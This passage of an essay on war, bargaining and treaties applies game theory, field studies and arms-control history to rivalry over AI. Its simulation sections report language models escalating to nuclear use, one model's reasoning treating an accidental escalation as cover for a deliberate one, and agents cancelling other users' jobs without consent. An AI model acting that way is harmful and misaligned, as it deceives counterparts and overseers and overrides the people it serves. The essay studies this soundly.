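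The two results are compatible because the games differ in how the present affects the future. In the repeated pairs, a war ended one round, and the same two players then started afresh with the same strengths. Each had a reason to build a reputation, and neither could eliminate the other. In Tingley's game, as in Fearon's model, power shifts within a continuing relationship, so a patient player cares more about the poor terms to come. Rivals who expect many separate disputes are in the first situation, but those who expect one side to gain a permanent lead through AGI are in the second, where patience does not reduce the incentive to strike first.

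The stakes were small. Five tokens were worth one yuan, so the basic cost of a war was about 15 US cents, and the students took home about $10. With so little money at risk, people may fight out of curiosity or to punish a mean offer, and they may trust someone who could betray them for a few cents. The result on the cost of war suggests that much higher stakes would make people more careful, but a real declining power would also have much more to lose by waiting.

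### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also had language models play national leaders. Two studies from 2024 tested models that are now long out of date. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

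The most detailed recent study is Payne (February 2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, from King's College London. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced a non-binding intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents and unauthorised attacks, the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

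| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Games in which its action was all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents in which the program escalated an action that was already extreme. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario built around fear of a first strike. Claude never chose all-out war, but it played only 14 times in the tournament, counting its game against itself twice. Its true rate of choosing all-out war could be as high as 19 percent per game, and it could still have chosen none in 14 by chance.

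Even when losing, no model ever used any of the eight available actions that gave something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent moved to a less aggressive action only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one deadline game it mostly held back for 18 turns, so Gemini came to predict restraint, and then it launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn. The theory of repeated games predicts this kind of attack when both sides know which turn is the last. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

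Payne reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned about acting before the balance of power shifted. But the scenario included a statement that the opportunity might not come again, and in one game Claude cited that line in its written reasoning as grounds for acting. Gemini often described its own unpredictability as a strategic asset, but the instructions had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Some of a model's apparent strategic character may therefore come from the role it was given.

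Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it. The evidence is thin because it comes from only one game per model against itself. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible, but they reached nuclear use on turn 6 and played until turn 40. Two copies of Gemini had low credibility and reached nuclear use on turn 1.

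The accidents are closer to Schelling's false alarms. An accident occurred in 86 percent of games, and the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate attack. The side responsible could have tried to explain it, but in several games the models' private reasoning treated it as an opportunity. Claude, for example, noted that an accidental escalation might provide cover for a deliberate one. A hotline between the two sides would not help much if the side responsible preferred to be misunderstood.

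The simulation had no inspectors, trade, binding agreements or outside enforcer. It is therefore evidence of how these models play when no institution restrains them, but not of whether an institution would restrain them. A model may also recognise an invented crisis as an exercise and play to win, as people do in board games. Every game ended with a winner, so a model that treated it as a contest would have had no reason to concede anything.

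### AI agents that share a resource

Other researchers test rules and mechanisms directly. In a 2025 tournament that Payne describes, models made nearly 32,000 choices in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents and did very badly as a result. A rule that restrains one model may therefore be unnecessary for another. *CoopEval* (2026) compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation between language-model agents in the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) observe that such studies score abstract payoffs rather than results a user would care about.

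Their own experiments, published in October 2026, used office tasks in which each agent worked for a different person but all drew on one limited resource. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that served everybody. They tested up to five models in each task, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max.

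In one task, 4 to 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small to run every job. The score was the value of the finished work as a percentage of the value achievable under the best possible plan.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can message each other | 30% | 12% |
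| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

The agents could also cancel or shrink one another's jobs, which is a small-scale version of disabling a rival. The GPT and Qwen agents did so without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Unlike a first strike, these cuts usually accompanied a better result for the group, because someone had to free up the budget, but they were still bad for the people whose jobs disappeared without warning. The more common failure was passivity. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent.

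Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the leader could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Every version did better than the leaderless team at every size. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single coordinator. Even an adviser with no power to punish improved results, which suggests that the agents' problem was more the lack of a shared plan than a lack of incentive to follow one.

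A second task gave a similar result. Four agents each wanted a software fix approved before a deadline, but there was not enough time to test all four fixes. Left to themselves, the Claude teams achieved about 80 percent of the best possible value, compared with 92 or 93 percent for the coordinator. With a leader and a published order of priority, they reached 97 percent. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader, using the published order as a focal point that nobody had to enforce.

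Talking had less consistent effects among AI agents than among the students in Nanjing. It helped in the computing task, where silent teams achieved almost nothing. In a task about booking urgent appointments at a full clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded for 70 percent of patients when they could message each other and 81 percent when they couldn't. They already shared patient notes, so the messages may have mostly distracted them.

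Changing the instructions helped most at the clinic. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent and Sonnet 5's from 65 to 92 percent. Both teams then did better than their coordinators. An institution for AI agents may be as simple as a few sentences in a prompt, if the agents follow instructions, as these did.

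That condition may fail in the contest Salib and Goldstein describe between people and an AI system with its own goals. None of the agents in these tasks could lose more than a slot or a share of a budget, and none faced an owner who might delete it. Their users' requests were also designed to leave room for compromise. A test closer to that contest would offer a model something that served its goals in return for restraint, give it a chance to gain by breaking the deal, and make both believable to the model.

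## Field evidence on trade, land rights and local dispute settlement

Field studies follow people who can lose a farm, a business or their lives, whereas the students who divided tokens in Nanjing risked a few dollars and the AI agents in the office tasks risked a share of a computing budget. Salib and Goldstein cite two such studies, one about Indian towns and one about Israeli voters, to support their claim that trade under AI rights would discourage violence.

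### What kind of trade keeps the peace

In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked Somnath, a Hindu pilgrimage centre on India's west coast, and killed an untold number of its people. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he could settle in the neighbouring port. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) attributes this kind of tolerance to the market access that Muslim merchants could offer. The pilgrimage to Mecca created the world's largest textile market, and non-Muslims could not enter it.

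Jha argues that trade protects a minority over the long run only under three conditions. The two groups must supply things that complement each other, because people have a reason to drive out competitors. Whatever makes each group useful must be hard for the other to copy or seize. The gains must also be shared, or the minority's wealth becomes a target in hard times. Trade across the Indian Ocean met all three conditions. The Muslim pilgrimage network was too large for Hindus to copy and impossible to steal. Any Muslim could join the trade, so competition among Muslims improved the terms for local people.

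To test this, Jha compared 59 towns that had been overseas trading ports before the eighteenth century with 529 other towns. The records of Hindu-Muslim riots covered 1850 to 1950, long after Europeans had broken Muslim dominance of the trade. About 10 percent of the old ports had at least one riot, compared with 39 percent of the other towns. After allowing for geography and political history, Jha found that the old ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns, although the ports were poorer and more religiously mixed. Between 1950 and 1995 they still had about half as many.

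Muslim merchants might have chosen places that were already peaceful. Jha therefore looked at natural harbours, which helped determine where medieval ports developed but had no obvious connection with tolerance. The estimates based on harbours are similar in size to the main ones but much less precise. Of six such estimates of the effect on a town's chance of having any riot, only one is statistically significant, even at the lenient 10 percent level. These estimates therefore do not rule out the possibility that merchants chose peaceful towns.

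Thirteen of the old ports had silted up by 1901 and could no longer receive ships from overseas, yet they were about as peaceful as the others. Ports that were active in the colonial period had no fewer riots than other towns. Continuing trade therefore does not explain why the old ports were peaceful.

Trade in general did not have this effect either. Towns on medieval inland trade routes had more riots than similar towns. Jha's explanation is that Hindus could easily copy a Muslim land network one stage at a time. Towns with Mughal mints, where Hindus and Muslims competed for rulers' patronage, had up to twice as many riots.

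Jha thinks the effect lasted because the traders had built customs and organisations that outlived the trade. One example is the Bohras, a Muslim community descended from Hindus who converted in the eleventh century. Their religious leader still influences members' choice of occupation, and many run hardware shops or other businesses that caste Hindus customarily avoided. They also pay for clinics that serve their neighbours. Surat, a medieval port and a Bohra centre, has a reputation for calm. Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away, has about the same proportion of Muslims but developed under the patronage of Muslim rulers. Riots there in 2002 lasted 24 days and killed more than 324 people.

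These local arrangements mattered most where the state had the least reason to protect minorities. After independence, for example, the old ports' advantage was greatest before elections in states with weak party competition, where politicians needed minority votes less. This is encouraging for rivals without a reliable enforcer. But the arrangements took centuries to develop, and most of the old ports still experienced at least one riot by 1995.

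### Stocks and votes in Israel

The Israeli study was a randomised trial, so its result does not depend on finding comparable towns. Jha and Shayo (2019) recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters for *Valuing Peace* about six weeks before the 2015 election. They gave 1,036 financial assets worth $50 or $100, or vouchers to buy some, and left the other 309 as a control group. Participants could trade up to a tenth of their holdings each week and lost that tenth if they made no decision. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys, and hardly any participants guessed that the surveys were connected to the trading.

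| Vote in 2015 | Control group | Given assets or vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing parties, which favoured restarting peace talks | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Right-wing parties, which were sceptical of talks | 35.8% | 31.2% |

Jha and Shayo had recruited extra centrist voters, who change their minds more easily. When they reweighted the sample to match the electorate, the left gained about 4 points and the right lost about 5. The difference in voting intentions was still there a year later among the 943 people who answered a follow-up survey.

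Each participant received a single stock or index fund, or a voucher for one, rather than the portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks that Salib and Goldstein describe. Israeli assets changed votes about as much as Palestinian ones did, so participants did not need a financial link to the other side. Those whose holdings the researchers had cashed out before the election shifted at least as much as those who still held them, so participants were not voting to protect their own investments. The trial seems to have worked by drawing attention to the economy as a whole. People who had not traded shares in the six months before the trial, in particular, became more likely to think that a peace agreement would help Israel's economy, but they did not expect to gain more from it themselves.

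The trial is good evidence that people become more willing to make concessions when they think about what a conflict is doing to their country's economy, but much weaker evidence that a side will spare a valuable trading partner. It included no Palestinians and did not measure violence. A shift of a few points in the vote would reduce violence only if it produced a different government, that government made an offer, and the other side accepted it.

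### Settling disputes without a court

Liberia's civil wars, which ended in 2003, displaced most of the population and destroyed many land records. Families came home to find others farming their plots, and few could rely on the courts. Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014), in *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?*, tested a programme that taught villagers to negotiate and to mediate between neighbours. Of 246 communities, 86 chosen at random received the training, which reached about 15 percent of adults. The training took eight days over about two months and covered solving problems, letting an opponent save face, and controlling anger.

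Nobody enforced the resulting settlements. In a follow-up study, *Engineering Informal Institutions*, Hartman, Blair and Blattman (2018) analysed the disputes as failed bargains, much as Fearon analysed war. The training was thus a field counterpart to the two minutes of chat that reduced fighting among the students in Nanjing.

After a year, 7 percent of residents in untrained communities had an unresolved land dispute, and the share in trained communities was about 2 percentage points lower. After three years the difference had disappeared, perhaps because the backlog from the war had cleared. Residents of trained communities had about as many disputes as those of untrained ones but handled them less aggressively.

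| Land disputes after three years that involved | Untrained communities | Estimated change from training |
|---|---|---|
| Any threats, property destruction or violence | 48% | 19 points lower |
| Threats | 41% | 16 points lower |
| Property destruction | 11% | 7 points lower |
| Violence between people | 20% | 6 points lower, but possibly by chance |

These figures come from 353 disputes, so the evidence is stronger for a fall in threats and trampled crops than for a fall in physical attacks. Residents also reported their own behaviour, and people who have taken a course on peaceful negotiation may be reluctant to admit to fighting. Hartman and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because people in trained communities did not give the answers the course encouraged on several other topics it covered, such as empathy.

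Blattman and colleagues also found more extrajudicial punishment in trained communities after one year, so a community that learns to settle its own disputes may also punish people without a court. The grant for the programme was $1.2 million, or about $100 for each of the more than 12,000 people trained. Hartman and colleagues estimated that the programme would pay for itself within three years only if preventing one violent dispute was worth twice the average Liberian's annual income.

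Private bodies can also abuse the power to settle disputes. Grossman (2020), in *The Politics of Order in Informal Markets*, surveyed 1,179 traders in 199 markets in Lagos, where traders' associations enforce agreements but can extort money from their members. The associations supported trade where the government actively interfered in the markets, but not where it was absent. If AI companies are similar, an industry body might work best under the threat of regulation.

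### When clearer rights help and when they provoke

After three years, residents of trained communities felt slightly less secure about their land, by 0.08 standard deviations on an index of property rights. Hartman and colleagues had expected calmer disputes to make them feel more secure. The loss was concentrated among people without political connections, whose score fell by 0.12, while the score of well-connected residents hardly changed. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation, but it fits other research showing that informal justice often favours the powerful. Villagers may have fought less partly because the weaker side had given up hope of a better hearing in court.

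Formal titles might do better, because an official record is harder for a local leader to reinterpret. They may also change attitudes. Fabbri and colleagues (2024) studied a land reform in Benin and report field-experimental evidence that formal property institutions make people more respectful of others' property. If so, property law could discourage theft even where no police are watching.

Under Brazilian law, squatters can gain a claim to farmland that its owner is not using, and owners and squatters in the Amazon have often fought over such land. When the government turns an area into a nature reserve or indigenous territory, occupying it no longer leads to a title. *Take What You Can*, a 2017 article by Thiemo Fetzer and Samuel Marden, estimates that this protection eliminated almost all local land conflict because there was no longer a title to win, even without any change in enforcement.

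Reform can also encourage violence, as Lee Alston, Gary Libecap and Bernardo Mueller had found earlier in their work on land reform in the Brazilian Amazon. Squatters who invaded a farm could prompt the government to expropriate it for them, and owners responded by forcibly evicting them. Both sides had a reason to act before officials decided the case. An AI treaty could produce a similar rush if it froze each country's computing power at its level on a future date. A limit based on a past date would not give countries this reason to rush.

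### Trade between countries

For rival states, the closest evidence comes from the history of trade and war between countries. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), John Oneal and Bruce Russett studied pairs of states from 1885 to 1992 and found that those more dependent on trade with each other had fewer military disputes, which included threats and shows of force as well as wars. Democracy and shared membership of international organisations had similar effects.

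Researchers have disagreed about whether trade promotes peace. According to Salib and Goldstein, a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider listed about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies linking it with conflict. That ratio is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, because many of the studies used overlapping records of the same disputes. Barbieri's earlier research on the years 1870 to 1938 had found that heavy dependence on trade made disputes more likely.

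Trade and peace could also be correlated because companies avoid trading with countries their own may soon fight. In 2004 Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other together, and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett reanalysed the data in 2010. They argued that large countries and close neighbours both trade more and fight more, and that trade does reduce conflict once the models of both trade and conflict account for size and distance. The finding depends on how researchers model the causes of war, and they cannot run an experiment to resolve the disagreement.

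Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found in 2008 that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with other countries. A country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them.

The standard counterexample is 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war despite being major trading partners. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care more about how much they expect to trade later than about how much they trade now. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits this view well, since the United States, its main trading partner, had just cut off its oil.

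A simple repeated-game calculation supports Copeland. Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to a state with a discount factor of 0.9. If the state expects trade to continue, trade is worth 100 today. If it sees a 30 percent chance each year that its partner will end trade for good, trade is worth only about 27. A war that would gain the state 50 is a bad choice in the first case and a good one in the second, even though current trade is the same. Export controls on AI chips may therefore weaken a rival's reason to keep the peace while slowing its progress, especially if the rival expects the controls to tighten.

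### Which contests over AI are similar

Most people in these studies lived under a government or among neighbours who could punish them. Few could hope to gain lasting power over everyone else by winning one fight.

Rival AI developers in the same country most closely resemble the parties in these studies. Courts can enforce their contracts, several firms are comparable in strength, and they expect to keep dealing with one another. But the studies measured only harm between the parties to a dispute, so they provide no evidence that companies on good terms with each other will protect the public from an unsafe release.

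The United States and China have comparable power and no government above them. The Liberian trial is more relevant to them than most because the villagers also had to keep their settlements without a court. But neighbours could shame anyone who broke a settlement, and the government and UN peacekeepers were watching for local disputes that might spread. Winning a boundary dispute also did not give a farmer a permanent advantage over the whole village, as reaching AGI first might give a state over its rivals. Research on trade between countries covers rivals without an enforcer, but researchers disagree most about cause and effect in that research.

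Humans and AI systems share some of these features for now, because governments can still punish AI companies and shut their systems down. Jha's conditions may be harder to meet. People can copy the weights and confiscate the chips that make an AI system useful to them, and the system may learn to do the work that makes people useful to it. Comparative advantage might still let both sides gain from trade, but Hindus and Muslims presumably also gained from trade in the towns on India's inland routes, and those towns had more riots than similar towns.

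Unequal power is a further problem, even if courts continue to work. Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shleifer, in *Securing Property Rights*, trace insecure property to a belief that the police and courts work badly and, when they do work, serve only the powerful. The first AI systems to hold property would depend on courts run by people, who would be both the stronger side and the judges. If AI systems later became stronger and gained influence over the courts, people could end up like the villagers without connections, with less violence around them but less confidence that they could keep what they owned.

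## The historical record of agreements between states

Two centuries of wars and treaties between states are the closest test of whether rules can restrain rivals who must enforce those rules themselves.

### How often fear starts a war

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found that only three of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 as American troops approached its border, and Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. All three also had other causes, and RAND regarded only the 1967 war as clearly preemptive.

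Fear of being attacked led to three of the 67 wars, or about 4 percent. To estimate the chance that a frightened government will attack, researchers would also have to count the crises in which leaders expected an attack and waited. If there were 30 such crises, fear led to war about 9 percent of the time, and if there were only six, a third of the time. Such wars can be terrible even if they are rare. The First World War was one of the three, and of the 67 only the Second World War killed more soldiers.

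Arms treaties explain little of this rarity, because arms inspectors and hotlines did not exist for most of the period. Reiter attributes it to politics, since the side that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose its allies' support, as Israel feared in 1973.

Preventive wars are more common than preemptive ones, though the count depends heavily on how researchers judge motives. Estimates of the share of 79 major wars since Napoleon that were preemptive or preventive range from 19 to 33 percent. If Reiter is right that preemptive wars are rare, nearly all of these were preventive. The historical record therefore gives more reason to worry that states will break promises when the balance of power changes than that they will attack in sudden alarm.

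### Ceasefires and borders

Enemies who have just stopped fighting have good reason to fear a surprise attack, and the terms of their ceasefires vary widely. Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) tests whether those terms affect how long peace lasts, using about four dozen ceasefires in wars between states since 1946. After allowing for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and how strong each side was, Fortna found that peace lasted longer when the agreement included measures such as a demilitarised zone, peacekeepers, an explicit outside guarantee or a joint commission to settle disputes.

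A demilitarised zone reduces what a surprise attack can achieve, because troops have to cross empty ground before they reach anything worth taking. The strip between North and South Korea is four kilometres wide, and the armistice of 1953 has prevented a second full-scale war even though no peace treaty followed. Monitors make a war by false alarm less likely, because they can help each government judge whether the other ordered a shooting at the border.

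Fortna, in *Peace Time*, found that states usually invest more in an agreement when peace is hardest to keep, which suggests that strong terms are not simply a sign that both sides already wanted peace. This pattern makes strong agreements look less effective than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 ceasefires follow bitter wars and 50 follow milder ones. With weak terms, 60 percent of the ceasefires after bitter wars collapse and 20 percent of those after milder wars. Strong terms cut these rates to 40 and 10 percent. If 40 of the ceasefires after bitter wars have strong terms but only 10 of those after milder wars do, then 17 of the 50 strong agreements fail, compared with 14 of the 50 weak ones, even though strong terms reduced the failure rate in both groups.

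Fortna's statistical controls remove some of this bias, but they cannot account for unmeasured factors, such as a leader's private conclusion that the war had been a mistake.

A settled border is a kind of property right between states, and neighbours who have one appear to fight less. Andrew Owsiak, in *Signing Up for Peace* (2012), studied neighbouring states from 1919 to 2001 and found fewer armed disputes between those that had signed agreements settling their whole border. Beth Simmons found in *Rules over Real Estate* (2005) that neighbours without a border dispute also trade more. But friendly neighbours find it easier to agree on a border, so friendship may explain both results.

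David Carter and Hein Goemans avoided part of this problem in *The Making of the Territorial Order* (2011) by asking where new borders came from. Borders that followed an older administrative line, such as the edge of a colonial province, led to fewer disputes than borders in new places. An old line gives both governments an obvious place to stop, as a focal point should, without making them friendlier. The comparison is imperfect, since officials may have drawn new lines mainly where trouble already existed.

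### Why rivals refuse inspectors

Treaties that limit weapons are much rarer than settled borders. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors who can catch cheating also learn things that would help an attacker, such as where defences are weak. An agreement has to reveal enough to reassure one side without revealing so much that it endangers the other.

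A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how these requirements can conflict. Lasting peace is worth a combined 100 to two states, A and B. War now would leave A with 50 and B with 40, and destroy the other 10. In each round, B can secretly spend 1 on a new weapon that has a 10 percent chance of working. If it works, B would get 90 from a war instead of 40. A round of cheating therefore gains B 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 on average.

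If A finds out, B loses its reward for keeping the agreement. That reward can be at most 10, the amount that peace saves. B therefore keeps the agreement if the chance of discovery is at least 40 percent. A will find out in the 10 percent of cases in which the weapon works, so inspectors have to catch a third of the remaining attempts.

Now suppose that the inspectors' findings also help A plan an attack. B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth about 45 to it, so an agreement can leave A with at most 55. If inspections raise A's value of war from 50 to 53, an agreement is still possible if detection is slightly better. If they raise it to 60, A would rather attack than accept any agreement B would offer. B foresees this and keeps the inspectors out.

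Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, no matter how decisive the weapon was. A state with perfect monitoring would see its rival cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would risk nothing by signing.

Iraq is their starkest case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned his palaces and the office responsible for both his personal security and hiding weapons. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. American forces later captured audiotapes in which he and his officials discussed whether inspections would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that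 he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track of that. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

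The superpowers had the same difficulty. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, once satellites could count missile silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because it covered missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night. American negotiators first demanded inspections at any time and place, until their government realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final arrangement gave inspectors access to one production site, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

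The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and more than one thing changed between failure and success. For example, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of INF talks. Governments also have motives that a model of inspection leaves out. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) argues that they seek advantage as well as stability and disarmament. If a state tries to limit only the weapons in which its rival leads, the rival may refuse even if both sides could check the treaty perfectly.

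Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that would report only whether a state was complying. The state would have to trust this party to keep its other secrets, and Iraq had good reason not to. Modest limits are also easier to check than bans. A few hidden nuclear weapons make little difference if a treaty lets a state keep a hundred, but they could be decisive under a total ban.

### Attacks on nuclear plants

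India and Pakistan have an agreement that directly restricts first strikes. In the 1980s Pakistani officials feared that India would bomb their uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor. On 31 December 1988 the two governments promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement entered into force in January 1991, and every 1 January since 1992 diplomats in New Delhi and Islamabad have exchanged lists of the sites it covers. The exchange in January 2026 was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

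No inspector checks the lists. Each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. India has repeatedly proposed extending the ban to civilian and economic targets, but Pakistan has always refused.

The agreement faced a severe test in May 2025, when the two countries fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rumours spread that it had also hit a suspected weapons store in the Kirana Hills. A senior Indian air force officer denied this, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported no release of radiation from any Pakistani nuclear site. The lists are confidential,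 so outsiders cannot check every target against them, but no attack on a listed installation is publicly known. The two governments exchanged new lists less than eight months after the fighting.

They might have shown the same restraint without an agreement. Both have nuclear weapons, and the wind could carry fallout from a wrecked reactor back across the border. But the agreement tells each government which buildings the other considers off limits, so neither can hit one and plausibly call it a mistake. Keeping the promise also requires them to give up very little. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and hard to hide, so the lists probably reveal few secrets.

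Iraq and Iran had inspectors but no mutual promise not to attack, and inspection did not protect them. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, although Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA was inspecting the site. The UN Security Council condemned the raid but imposed no sanctions. Drawing on Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, though by a slower technical route. The raid may therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb but made Iraq more determined to build one.

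In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection of its civilian plants. Coe and Vaynman argue that the agreement left out military bases because inspectors there might have identified targets for a future attack. The United States withdrew in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the limits. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which IAEA inspectors had been visiting.

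Iran then kept inspectors out of its enrichment sites, and a year later the IAEA still could not verify how much enriched uranium the country had, according to Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026). By then there had been a second war. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end it, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) described the return of inspectors as a key part of the deal. But Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) quoted an Iranian spokesman as saying that Iran had no plan to let them into the damaged sites. By November the conflict had become what Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) called a "frozen war of rival blockades".

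India and Pakistan made promises to each other, while Israel had promised Iraq and Iran nothing. The IAEA could report a violation but could not stop an air raid. India and Pakistan could also answer an attack with nuclear weapons, while Iraq and Iran could not. Because these differences occur together, the cases cannot show how much of India and Pakistan's restraint came from the mutual promise and how much from fear of retaliation.

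Inspection can even strengthen the motive for a preventive attack by confirming how close a rival is to a weapon. Tan expected the same problem near the end of a race for AGI. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked in 2025, though Israel must have planned the operation well before that. After the attack, inspectors could tell the attackers much less than before. Bombing a programme may delay it, but it may also leave the attacker knowing less about what remains.

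### Making a surprise attack useless

During the Cold War the superpowers tried to reduce both the fear of a surprise attack and the advantage of launching one. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. According to the American Foreign Service Association's history *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, the crisis gave leaders on both sides their first real impetus for nuclear arms control. In 1963 the two governments set up the hotline, a direct teletype link. They first used it in a serious crisis during the June 1967 war, when each side explained what its warships in the Mediterranean were doing.

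In *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, Krepon (1998) describes similar measures that followed, including agreed rules for the two navies, but says they were clearly secondary to formal arms control. A hotline also does not change the payoffs of a first strike.

The design of weapons does affect those payoffs. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If every missile carries ten warheads, an attacker can fire 20 missiles, destroy all 100 of its rival's, and have 80 left. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker has to fire all 100 to destroy 50, which leaves the victim with 50 missiles and the attacker with none. Submarines and mobile launchers also reduce the gain from striking first, because the attacker cannot be sure of finding them.

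The START II treaty of 1993 would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it never entered into force. Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited each side's defences against long-range missiles.

The two treaties were connected because defences can make a first strike more attractive. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival can shoot down 100. If the country strikes first, 900 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900, its defences can stop the 100 that remain. Defences that are nearly useless against a full attack may therefore work against weakened retaliation. By limiting its defences, each superpower left itself open to retaliation, which gave the other less reason to fear an attack.

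The superpowers also had other reasons for the treaties. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the search for stability does not explain the course of the negotiations. In his view, both superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their shared dominance, because they feared those challenges could lead to war between them. If so, the treaties lasted partly because both sides wanted to preserve that dominance.

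The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty of 1990 dealt with surprise attack by tanks and aircraft. *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, an article written when the treaty was almost complete, estimated that in many categories the Soviet-led alliance would scrap as many as ten weapons for every one that NATO gave up. The Soviet Union would then have had to rebuild its forces before attacking, which would have given NATO months of warning instead of days. But the Soviet alliance was already collapsing, so the threat would probably have shrunk even without the treaty.

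New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, as Advance.hr's *Kremlj traži hitne nuklearne pregovore* (2026) recounts. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

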